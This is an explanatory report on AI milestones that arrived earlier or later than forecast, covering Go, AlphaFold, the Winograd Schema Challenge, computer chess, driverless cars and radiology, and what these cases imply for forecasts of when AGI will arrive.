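# AI milestones that came earlier than forecast, and what they imply for AGI timelines

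## What it means for an AI milestone to arrive early

An AI milestone is a stated capability whose arrival can be dated, such as beating the best human Go players or earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasters have predicted dates for many such milestones. Some arrived well before those dates and some well after, and people now use both as evidence about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, although almost every forecast uses its own definition.

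Much of that argument is about AGI's reference class, the set of past cases whose frequencies a forecaster uses to estimate a new case. Forecasters who compare AGI with technologies that spread slowly, or that developers repeatedly postponed, get a late date. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, includes an argument of this type, that many years of work and billions of dollars had left the deployment of driverless cars roughly where it stood five or ten years before. Forecasters who compare AGI with AI milestones that arrived earlier than forecast get an earlier date.

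Both comparisons appeared in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 forecasters worked in teams and wrote down their reasons. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) collects those reasons. One team noted that machine-learning research was reaching milestones faster than expected. Another recorded the counterargument that AI development had missed its forecast dates before. A third attributed the disagreement among its members to how much history they considered. Those who forecast early dates extrapolated from the previous year or two, while those who forecast late dates recalled about 75 years of optimistic predictions.

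Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about AI's future are more about the history of technological change than about the technology itself. They are writing about whether AGI would transform society, and their argument applies only partly to disputes over dates. Deciding which past cases resemble AGI takes judgement, but once the terms are fixed, we can check the record to see whether a milestone arrived earlier than forecast.

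### Generalists and specialists

Superforecasters and domain experts appear throughout this debate. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. A domain expert is a forecaster chosen for knowledge of the field, here usually AI.

Superforecasters have a large advantage on short-term questions. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster takes a question about the driverless-car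 company Waymo, examines its wording, looks for a base rate (how often or how fast such things have happened), and then studies how earlier technologies spread. Their adoption curves start slowly, steepen and then flatten, and he judged that Waymo was probably at the start of the steep part. Comparison with past technologies can therefore lead a forecaster to expect fast progress as well as slow.

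It is much less clear that superforecasters' skill carries over to AGI. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence of their accuracy in technical fields, over long periods, or on events unlike any they have forecast before.

Domain experts know their field, but who counts as an expert depends on who selects them. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote the 2022 tournament's report on how it chose its experts. Two analysts sorted applicants by publication record and work history, with a third to settle disagreements. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament's experts were therefore not a cross-section of AI research.

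### From a belief about timing to a date

Forecasters usually give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The 50% year is the median date. Here, a milestone is early if it arrived before the median date of a named forecast, and late if it had not arrived by then.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey answered by 352 machine-learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences. One milestone was to perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest that is hard even for the best young mathematicians. The survey asked some respondents by what year the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Their median answers were 15, 35 and 55 years away, or 2031, 2051 and 2071 (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress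 in AI*, 2016). An arrival in 2040 would be eleven years before the 50% date but still well inside the range. An arrival in 2025 would fall in the first tenth of the distribution, which is a much stronger sign that the forecast was off.

Other respondents answered the reverse question, giving the probability that the milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Their median answers were 5%, 20% and 50%, which puts the 50% point at 2066, fifteen years later than under the first wording, although the two questions are logically equivalent. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which wording yields better forecasts, so they combined them. They fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve whose cumulative probability rises from zero towards 100%, to each respondent's three answers, averaged all the curves, and found when the average crossed 50%. For the Putnam contest, that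 was after 33.8 years, or about 2050. This is earlier than either raw median, which is possible because the average curve can differ from a typical respondent's if a few people who expect early success raise its early part considerably.

The survey also supplied the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which recurs in this literature and means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey had asked about a less demanding milestone, a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, so later forecast dates for HLMI do not by themselves show that researchers had grown more pessimistic.

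### Three choices behind the word "early"

Whether a milestone arrived early depends on whose forecast it is compared with. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. By his reckoning, superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. The same events were therefore early by the forecasts of superforecasters and AI experts, and a little late by those of company leaders.

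Even a single forecaster can give more than one date to measure progress against. Todd points out that *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, followed its authors' modal forecast (the single most likely course of events), which was earlier than their median. Progress that lags behind the scenario may still be on time by the median forecast. It also matters when a forecast was made. Participants in the 2022 tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

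What counts as arrival? Forecasting questions have used at least three standards:

- **Feasible in a laboratory.** The 2016 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to.
- **Publicly shown.** The 2022 tournament asked when a system would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of".
- **In use, or at least on sale.** The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) required a commercially available system whose running cost is at most five times that of equivalent human labour.

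These dates can be years apart. Outsiders cannot observe the first date, because a laboratory may be able to do something and never try. Anyone who scores the 2016 forecasts by the date of a public demonstration is using a later event than the one the researchers forecast, and will count some on-time milestones as late.

Relying on public demonstration can also date a milestone too late, because researchers may not run the required test. The tournament's "advanced AI" question required a single system to meet four conditions, including scoring well on a programming benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for scoring AI systems) and learning the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. One team remarked that researchers might choose another game, in which case the capability could exist for years while the question stayed open.

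In the 2022 tournament, AGI would count as having arrived when the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirmed it. For the 2026 panel, more than half of the panelists must agree that AGI exists. In both cases, forecasters are predicting a judgment, which can come before or after AGI itself. Reports can easily obscure this distinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented forecasts of what panelists would say as if they were plain probabilities, and the institute revised both the post and the report behind it after critics objected.

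The 2022 superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In a survey shortly after the tournament, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, a lower probability despite the extra 20 years. That survey named no judge and defined AGI by cheap machines that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply. Hadshar calls the forecasters' views apparently inconsistent. The gap does not isolate the effect of the judge, because the definition also changed and the later survey did not reward accuracy. But it does show that a forecast of "AGI by 2050" conveys little unless it specifies how AGI is defined and judged.

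A hypothetical case shows how each choice can change whether a milestone counts as early. Suppose that in 2020 two groups forecast when AI will prepare a household's tax return as well as a qualified accountant does. The median forecast is 2026 among the AI researchers and 2030 among the superforecasters. In 2028 a laboratory demonstrates a system and declares the milestone reached. Households begin to use it in 2031. An association of accountants finds that the 2028 system mishandles foreign income, and accepts only an improved version that the laboratory demonstrates in 2032.

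| Whose forecast | What counts as arrival | Who judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2030) | Public demonstration | The laboratory | Two years early |
| AI researchers (2026) | Public demonstration | The laboratory | Two years late |
| Superforecasters (2030) | Household use | The laboratory | One year late |
| Superforecasters (2030) | Public demonstration | The accountants | Two years late |

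Someone compiling this record at the end of 2031 would know that the milestone was at least a year late by the accountants' standard, but not how much longer it would take. Statisticians call this censoring: the full delay can't be measured until the milestone arrives. This doesn't affect early milestones, because their arrival dates are already known.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

The label "early" compares one event with one date. To judge a forecaster over many events, researchers commonly use the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, and exactly one arrives:

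The squared gap is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for the arrival and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 for each of the other nine. The Brier score is the average of all ten, (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09.

Always saying 50% would score 0.25. The forecaster in the example is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so the forecasts implied that one of the ten milestones would arrive, even though that milestone looks like a bad miss when taken alone. Similarly, a calibrated forecaster who gives median dates should see about half of all milestones arrive earlier than those dates.

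Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. A forecaster who had given 70% to the milestone that arrived and 5% to each of the others would have scored about 0.01, because those forecasts also distinguish the events that happened from those that did not.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard as of October 2025. The institute has since adopted a Brier Index, which Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes as the same score on a scale from 0 to 100%, where constant coin-flip guesses get 50% and perfect foresight gets 100%. The change doesn't affect the rankings. Scores are comparable only across similar questions, because easy questions produce low Brier scores for everyone. No forecast of an AGI date after 2026 has a score yet.

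### Who is sceptical now

In 2022, superforecasters were more cautious than domain experts about when AGI would arrive, which fits the common description of the dispute as one between cautious generalists and bolder specialists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, while the experts gave 9%, though only five experts answered. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, both conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The two questions defined AGI differently and went to different groups, so the figures cannot measure how far anyone's views moved. But people who think superforecasters should bring their AGI dates forward can no longer argue that superforecasters lag behind the experts, and have to base their case on the record of the milestones themselves.

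## Three early arrivals: Go, protein structure and commonsense language tests

People who think AI tends to arrive earlier than forecast often point to champion-level Go and protein structure prediction. A less famous case is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of commonsense language understanding on which AI systems went from near chance to about 90% in little over three years. We can work out how early the Go result was because several people had forecast a year for it. The other two results also surprised many people, but hardly anyone had forecast when they would happen.

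### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to enclose more territory. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Go was the obvious next target. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained why it looked much harder. A Go player has about 200 possible moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess. A chess program can also judge a position roughly by adding up the values of the pieces, but Go stones are identical, and their worth depends on whether their group will survive. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told the newspaper that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go.

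Others expected it much sooner. Three weeks later, Finney (1997) reported in *Re: Computers and games* that players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game about future events, gave about a 60% chance that a computer would become Go champion before 2020.

People in the field also forecast an easier milestone. In 1997, according to computer-go.info, Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1-dan, a strong amateur grade just above the level of the best programs of the time. John Tromp, an amateur of about that strength, thought their answers optimistic and bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) recounts that he won the bet in 2010 by four games to none, but lost 3–1 to a program called Zen in January 2012, about a year after the bet's deadline.

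Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, was more confident about top-level play. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that engineers could build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years. He planned to use brute force, with hardware examining more than 100 trillion positions per second, about a million times Deep Blue's 1997 speed.

The best-known forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone. In 2014 a Wired reporter asked him when a machine would beat a professional without a handicap (extra stones that the weaker player places before the game starts). "I think maybe ten years," he answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The reporter thought even ten years might be too optimistic (*The Mystery of Go*, 2014).

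David Levy, a chess master who had correctly predicted that a program would beat the world chess champion in 1997, expected an even longer wait for Go. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, written a month before AlphaGo's most famous match, he admits that he had been telling people it would take until about 2035. He reasoned that strong Go players often cannot explain why one position is better than another. He thought programmers could not put this knowledge into a program if they could not get it from experts.

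#### The trend before AlphaGo

Around 2005, programmers found a way to do without most of that knowledge. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, describe the technique, Monte Carlo tree search. From a given position, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many thousands of times. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and those after move B only 54%, A is probably better. The program then spends more of its simulations on the moves that look promising, so it searches them more deeply.

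Go programs improved quickly. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, the handicap they needed to beat professionals fell from eight stones in 2008 to seven in 2010 and six by 2011. By 2014, Crazy Stone needed four. On the online server KGS, Zen rose from 1-dan in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012, still well below professional level. Then progress slowed. Schaeffer and his co-authors expected programs to match the best humans "eventually" and gave no date.

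A sign of faster progress to come appeared in December 2014. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey had trained a neural network to imitate professionals' moves, and it won 86% of its games against an older program, GNU Go, without searching ahead. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, MIT Technology Review published an article that month under a headline that neural networks looked set to beat the best human players.

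#### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo, developed by Google DeepMind, combined tree search with two kinds of neural network. The policy network gives each legal move in a board position a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, and then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, and was trained on positions from the program's own games.

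During a game, AlphaGo built a tree of possible continuations. At each point in the tree it followed the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) / (1 + N(a)),

where Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c is a weight. A move with a probability of 0.4 starts with a bonus of 0.4c, but after nine tries the bonus is only 0.04c and the move must rely on its results. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the outcome of one quick simulated game, and used the answer to update every move on the path. The policy network therefore reduced the number of moves the program had to consider, and the value network reduced how far ahead it had to look.

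This also got round Levy's obstacle. Nobody had to explain what made a position good, because the networks learned it from examples.

#### The result, and how much of it was hardware

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the three-time European champion, by five games to none in October 2015, though he won two of five faster, informal games. DeepMind did not announce the match until January 2016. Silver and Hassabis (2016) also reported in *AlphaGo* that a single-machine version had won all but one of 500 games against other Go programs. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

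The day before that match began, Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, questioned how far AlphaGo was above the trend. Its largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which suit neural networks. Crazy Stone used slightly fewer than 48 ordinary processors and no GPUs. DeepMind's tests showed that hardware alone could move AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, and its smallest version, with 48 processors and one GPU, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. Brundage estimated that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported playing strength, but that trend came from small teams with small computers. It was unclear whether AlphaGo was ahead of a trend adjusted for effort, data and hardware.

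The adjustment is fair, but it does not explain the whole jump. Even without tree search, AlphaGo outperformed all earlier programs that used it, so the networks were also an advance. In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself and won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while the earlier version had used 48. The large cluster brought the result forward, but within two years better methods had made it unnecessary during play. AlphaGo Zero still needed millions of practice games, so it did not reach a stricter milestone in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, which limited the program to as many games as the best human players have played.

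#### How early it was

Most of these forecasters gave one year or a range instead of a full set of probabilities, so the table treats each figure as a best guess. It compares Coulom's forecast with the Fan Hui match, because he was asked about beating a professional without a handicap, and everyone else's with the Lee Sedol match.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | 100 years, perhaps longer | About 80 years early |
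| Foresight Exchange players | 1997 | 60% chance before 2020 | Within the period |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | Within 10 years | Within the period |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | About 2015 | One year late |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About 10 years | More than 8 years early |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | 5 years at most | Within the period |
| David Levy | Up to 2016 | About 2035 | About 19 years early |

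In Brundage's account, Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend in playing strength, and Bowling, who had led the team that essentially solved a form of poker, answered a question at a conference. Lee was ranked below Ke Jie, the top player, in 2016. AlphaGo beat Ke in May 2017, and using that date would change the verdicts by only about a year.

Go therefore fell very early by the most quoted forecasts, and roughly on time by several others. No one had surveyed experts systematically, and Brundage thought the claim that experts expected another decade was arguably cherry-picked. The two forecasts based on explicit extrapolation, Hsu's and Yamashita's, came close. Hsu was partly lucky, because he had expected brute force to work and Monte Carlo methods to play no significant role.

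### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In his 1972 Nobel lecture, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape, which suggested that a computer might one day predict the shape from the sequence.

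There is no known forecast from before 2018 that gave a date for when computers would reliably predict protein structures. Hsu's 2007 article on Go listed protein folding among the "forbidding challenges" to which researchers were applying brute force, but did not say when they might succeed. The claim that the solution came early rests mainly on what scientists said afterwards. In DeepMind's announcement of its 2020 result, Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then president of the Royal Society, said it had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

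#### A blind test every two years

We can measure progress before the breakthrough unusually well because the biologist John Moult and colleagues have run a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not yet published, so nobody can tune a method to the answers. Teams receive only the sequences and submit predicted shapes, which independent assessors compare with the measurements.

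The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and find what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages. If a prediction places 40% of amino acids within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores 70. Moult regarded a score of around 90 as roughly competitive with laboratory measurement.

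The best team's median score on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative whose shape a program can copy, stayed at roughly 30 to 40 from 2006 to 2016. But teams made a useful advance in predicting which amino acids touch in the folded protein. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across many species reveals which parts touch. Between the 2014 and 2016 contests, the precision of the best contact predictions rose from 27% to 47%, as teams began applying neural networks to these comparisons.

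#### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

DeepMind's first AlphaFold took the idea further. Its network predicted the distance between each pair of amino acids and the uncertainty of each prediction, and a separate step then adjusted the chain until its shape fitted the predicted distances. In the 2018 contest, its median score on the hardest proteins was just under 60. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior et al., 2020) reports that AlphaFold produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, compared with 14 for the next best team.

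DeepMind redesigned the system for 2020. The new network compared related sequences and estimated how each pair of amino acids was arranged, repeatedly using each result to update the other, and it predicted atom positions directly. It was trained on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had deposited in a public database over several decades. Its median score was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest.

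The 2020 score would have looked very unlikely to someone who extended the flat trend from 2006 to 2016, but it was much less surprising after 2018. Mohammed AlQuraishi (2018), a computational biologist, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the field had made about two contests' worth of progress in one. Scores on the hardest proteins had risen by nearly 20 points since 2016, and another equal rise would have brought them to just under 80 in 2020. The actual score was perhaps eight or nine points higher than that. Ramakrishnan may well have been right about what many of his colleagues expected before 2018, but without a dated forecast we cannot say how many years early the result was.

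By CASP's standard, the milestone dates from 2020, but some of what biologists wanted from a solution came later or is still missing. Moult told Nature that year that the problem was solved "in some sense". CASP had mostly tested predictions of the shapes of single proteins. AlphaFold did not explain how a protein chain finds its shape, and it was much less informative about proteins that have no fixed shape, move between several shapes, or change when they bind to something else. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs presented in 2024, could predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, with varying accuracy.

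### Commonsense language tests

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Readers see at once that "it" means the trophy, and that it would mean the suitcase if "large" were changed to "small". Grammar and word order are the same in both versions, so they can't settle the answer, and Levesque expected that a machine would need common sense about objects and containers. Guessing scores 50%, and people score above 90% in most studies.

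*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, reviews the history of the test, which several of them had helped to create or run. They recall that the task seemed far beyond the technology of the time, but they cite no forecast of the year a machine would succeed, and none seems to be on record. Critics did predict how it would happen. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The language researcher Ed Hovy thought that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably work it out.

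#### From near chance to 90%

Early programs tried to extract the facts from a sentence, look up relevant knowledge and reason about it. The main difficulty was preparing the input for the reasoning step. One such program solved 84% of the examples when a person prepared its input, but fewer than half when software did. At the challenge's only contest, in 2016, six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems taken from books and other published text, and the best scored 58%. Two years later, a program that searched the web for relevant knowledge was the first to beat chance on the whole standard set of 273 sentences, scoring 57%.

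Then researchers tried language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. One simple method is to replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choose the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. In 2018 this approach reached 64%. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% by giving a model extra training on similar problems. Kocijan was a graduate student, as Hovy had imagined. That November, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1%. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 88.3% without such training.

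Replacement tests did not stay difficult for much longer. SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks that included Winograd schemas, appeared in 2019 with an average human score of 89.8 and a best machine score of 71.5. By January 2021 two systems had passed the human score. Sakaguchi's team had built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems written by paid online workers. To remove questions with word patterns that gave away the answer, the team trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and discarded questions that more than three quarters of the classifiers answered correctly. The best model at first scored 79% on the filtered set. By 2021 the best score was 91%, compared with 94% for people.

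#### Did the models use shortcuts?

Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of this progress was an illusion created by lenient scoring, clues left in the sentences, and knowledge that leaked in from the training data. When they corrected for these problems, existing models performed significantly worse.

Another team found that simple word association could solve 37 of the 273 standard sentences. For example, people often speak of repairing a roof but rarely of repairing a tree. A program that got all 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would score about 57%. A program scoring 90% must have answered at least 88% of those 236 correctly. Word association of this kind therefore explains the 2018 scores much better than the 2019 scores, although the sentences may contain subtler clues that nobody has identified.

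In reply to the wider objection, Kocijan and colleagues note that Elazar's team studied models with extra training on the task, so the analysis does not cover models like GPT-3 that had none. This answers the charge that models had merely learned the format of the test, but it does not rule out leakage, because GPT-3 learned from text on the web, where the test sentences had been available since 2011.

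Kocijan and colleagues nevertheless agree with the critics about what the scores mean. Models that chose the right answer often could not identify the right explanation for it, and the reviewers concluded that their challenge was easy to score but not an adequate test of common sense. The milestone reached by 2019 was a high score on the test, and its creators did not accept that machines had acquired common sense.

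More recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing five examples, a few points below the specially trained model of 2021. *WinoWhat* (Gevers et al., 2025) reworded WinoGrande sentences while keeping their meaning, and found that all the models tested did significantly worse. Memorised test questions explained little of the drop, which suggests that the models depended partly on the wording. But the paper tested openly available models, not the strongest of 2025. Developers of leading models now rarely publish scores on these tests, and there seem to be no published results for the strongest 2026 models on the reworded version. It is therefore still unclear whether current systems rely on shortcuts to answer these questions.

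### What the three cases have in common, and where they differ

In all three cases, people expected success to require something that turned out to be unnecessary. Levy thought a Go program would need knowledge that experts could not put into words. Many researchers had approached protein structure through the physics of folding, which AlphaFold did not simulate. The Winograd challenge was meant to require common sense. Each time, a neural network instead learned from a very large number of examples. A forecaster who is wrong about the method can easily be wrong about the date, because the forecast date usually depends on how long the expected method would take.

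Each milestone also came soon after the new method first showed promise. Fifteen months passed between Clark and Storkey's Go network and the defeat of Lee Sedol, two years between the first AlphaFold and the second, and less than a year and a half between the first language-model scores above 60% and the score of 90%. Forecasts made after those first signs could have been much more accurate than forecasts made before them. But such signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, and choosing only successful cases makes them look more reliable than they are.

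DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold could each do only the task they were designed for. Both tasks had a clear measure of success and plenty of suitable data, either from games or from decades of laboratory work. The language models that solved the Winograd challenge were trained mainly to predict text. Reaching 90% did require extra training on similar problems, but GPT-3 came within two points of that score without any, and it could also translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic. An early result from a specialised system is mainly evidence about that task, so the language result is probably more relevant to AGI, although it has the weakest evidence of the three that anyone's forecast was wrong.

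## Milestones that came late: computer chess, driverless cars and automated radiology

Many people overestimated what success in Go, protein structure and the Winograd challenge would require. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell underestimated what chess would require, as did several companies with driving and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton with radiology. People who doubt early AGI dates often cite these three delays, but the delays had different causes.

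### Chess

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints parts of a 1957 speech in which Simon and Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years. They said a computer would become world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also said most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction is the easiest to score. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

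Simon accepted that he had the date wrong, by a factor of four according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. But he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email discussion with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was presumably giving himself credit for the direction of progress.

Computer chess was delayed mainly because researchers underestimated the problem. Simon and Newell relied on heuristics, rules of thumb like those people use to steer a search towards promising options. *ComputerChess History*, which dates from shortly before Kasparov's defeat, explains that researchers "grossly under-estimated" the complexity of human thought and the difficulty of modelling it. Deep Blue won largely without modelling human thought, by examining more than 100 million positions a second.

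No computer of the 1950s came close to that speed, and some researchers badly underestimated how much computing power they would need. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, doubted that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704 (Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*).

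Deep Blue could only play chess, so its late arrival is as weak a guide to AGI timelines as AlphaGo's early arrival. Some early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. If they had been right, the long wait for a chess champion would have been a reason to expect a long wait for AGI.

### Driverless cars

Technology companies and carmakers made many promises about driverless cars in the 2010s. Four of the best known had dates.

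| Who | Made in | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Three years late |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Ford | 2016 | Cars without a steering wheel will carry paying passengers in 2021 | Missed; Ford closed its driverless venture in 2022 |
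| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Missed, and still far off in 2026 |

This report judges Brin's prediction against October 2020, when Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, opened rides without a safety driver to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Waymo's cars still had steering wheels, but the service otherwise did roughly what Ford had promised, a year before Ford's date. Ford didn't meet its own forecast, but the forecast was nearly right for the industry if a small suburban service counts.

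Growth came much later. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with a public service when Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa that September. So the claim that driverless cars have barely advanced, which some people use to argue for late AGI dates, is out of date.

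Waymo's cars still carry passengers only inside defined areas, which covered about 60 square miles in Nashville and 50 in San Diego when those services opened (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*). In October 2026 the company began adding nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A car that meets a confusing situation can request guidance from a remote worker, although Waymo says the car continues to do the driving. The economics are unproven. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in the state regulator's data that Waymo completed about 1.5 million rides in California in September, but its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

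#### Why a good demonstration was not enough

The main cause of delay was poor reliability, especially in rare situations. In the cities that Waymo studied, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. A driverless car that made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles on average would have about a 76% chance of driving the 2,800 miles from Los Angeles to New York without making one, which would be an impressive demonstration. But if every such mistake injured someone, the car would have about 26 times as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers.

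It also takes a long time to show that a driverless car is safe. If a fleet drives N miles without an injury crash, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/N crashes per mile. Showing that the fleet matches human drivers on injuries would therefore take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. Deaths are much rarer, roughly one per 80 million miles on American roads, so the same test would take about 240 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars did not cover that distance until 2026.

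By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than human drivers in the same areas (El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026)). These figures come from Waymo itself and cover only five cities, but they suggest that the company has largely solved the reliability problem in the areas it serves.

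Regulation mattered too. In 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. But Waymo stayed small for years even in Arizona, where the rules were permissive, so permits do not seem to have been the main obstacle.

### Radiology

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates the prediction from the advice. Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images was within his expertise,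 but whether hospitals would then need fewer radiologists depended on many things outside it.

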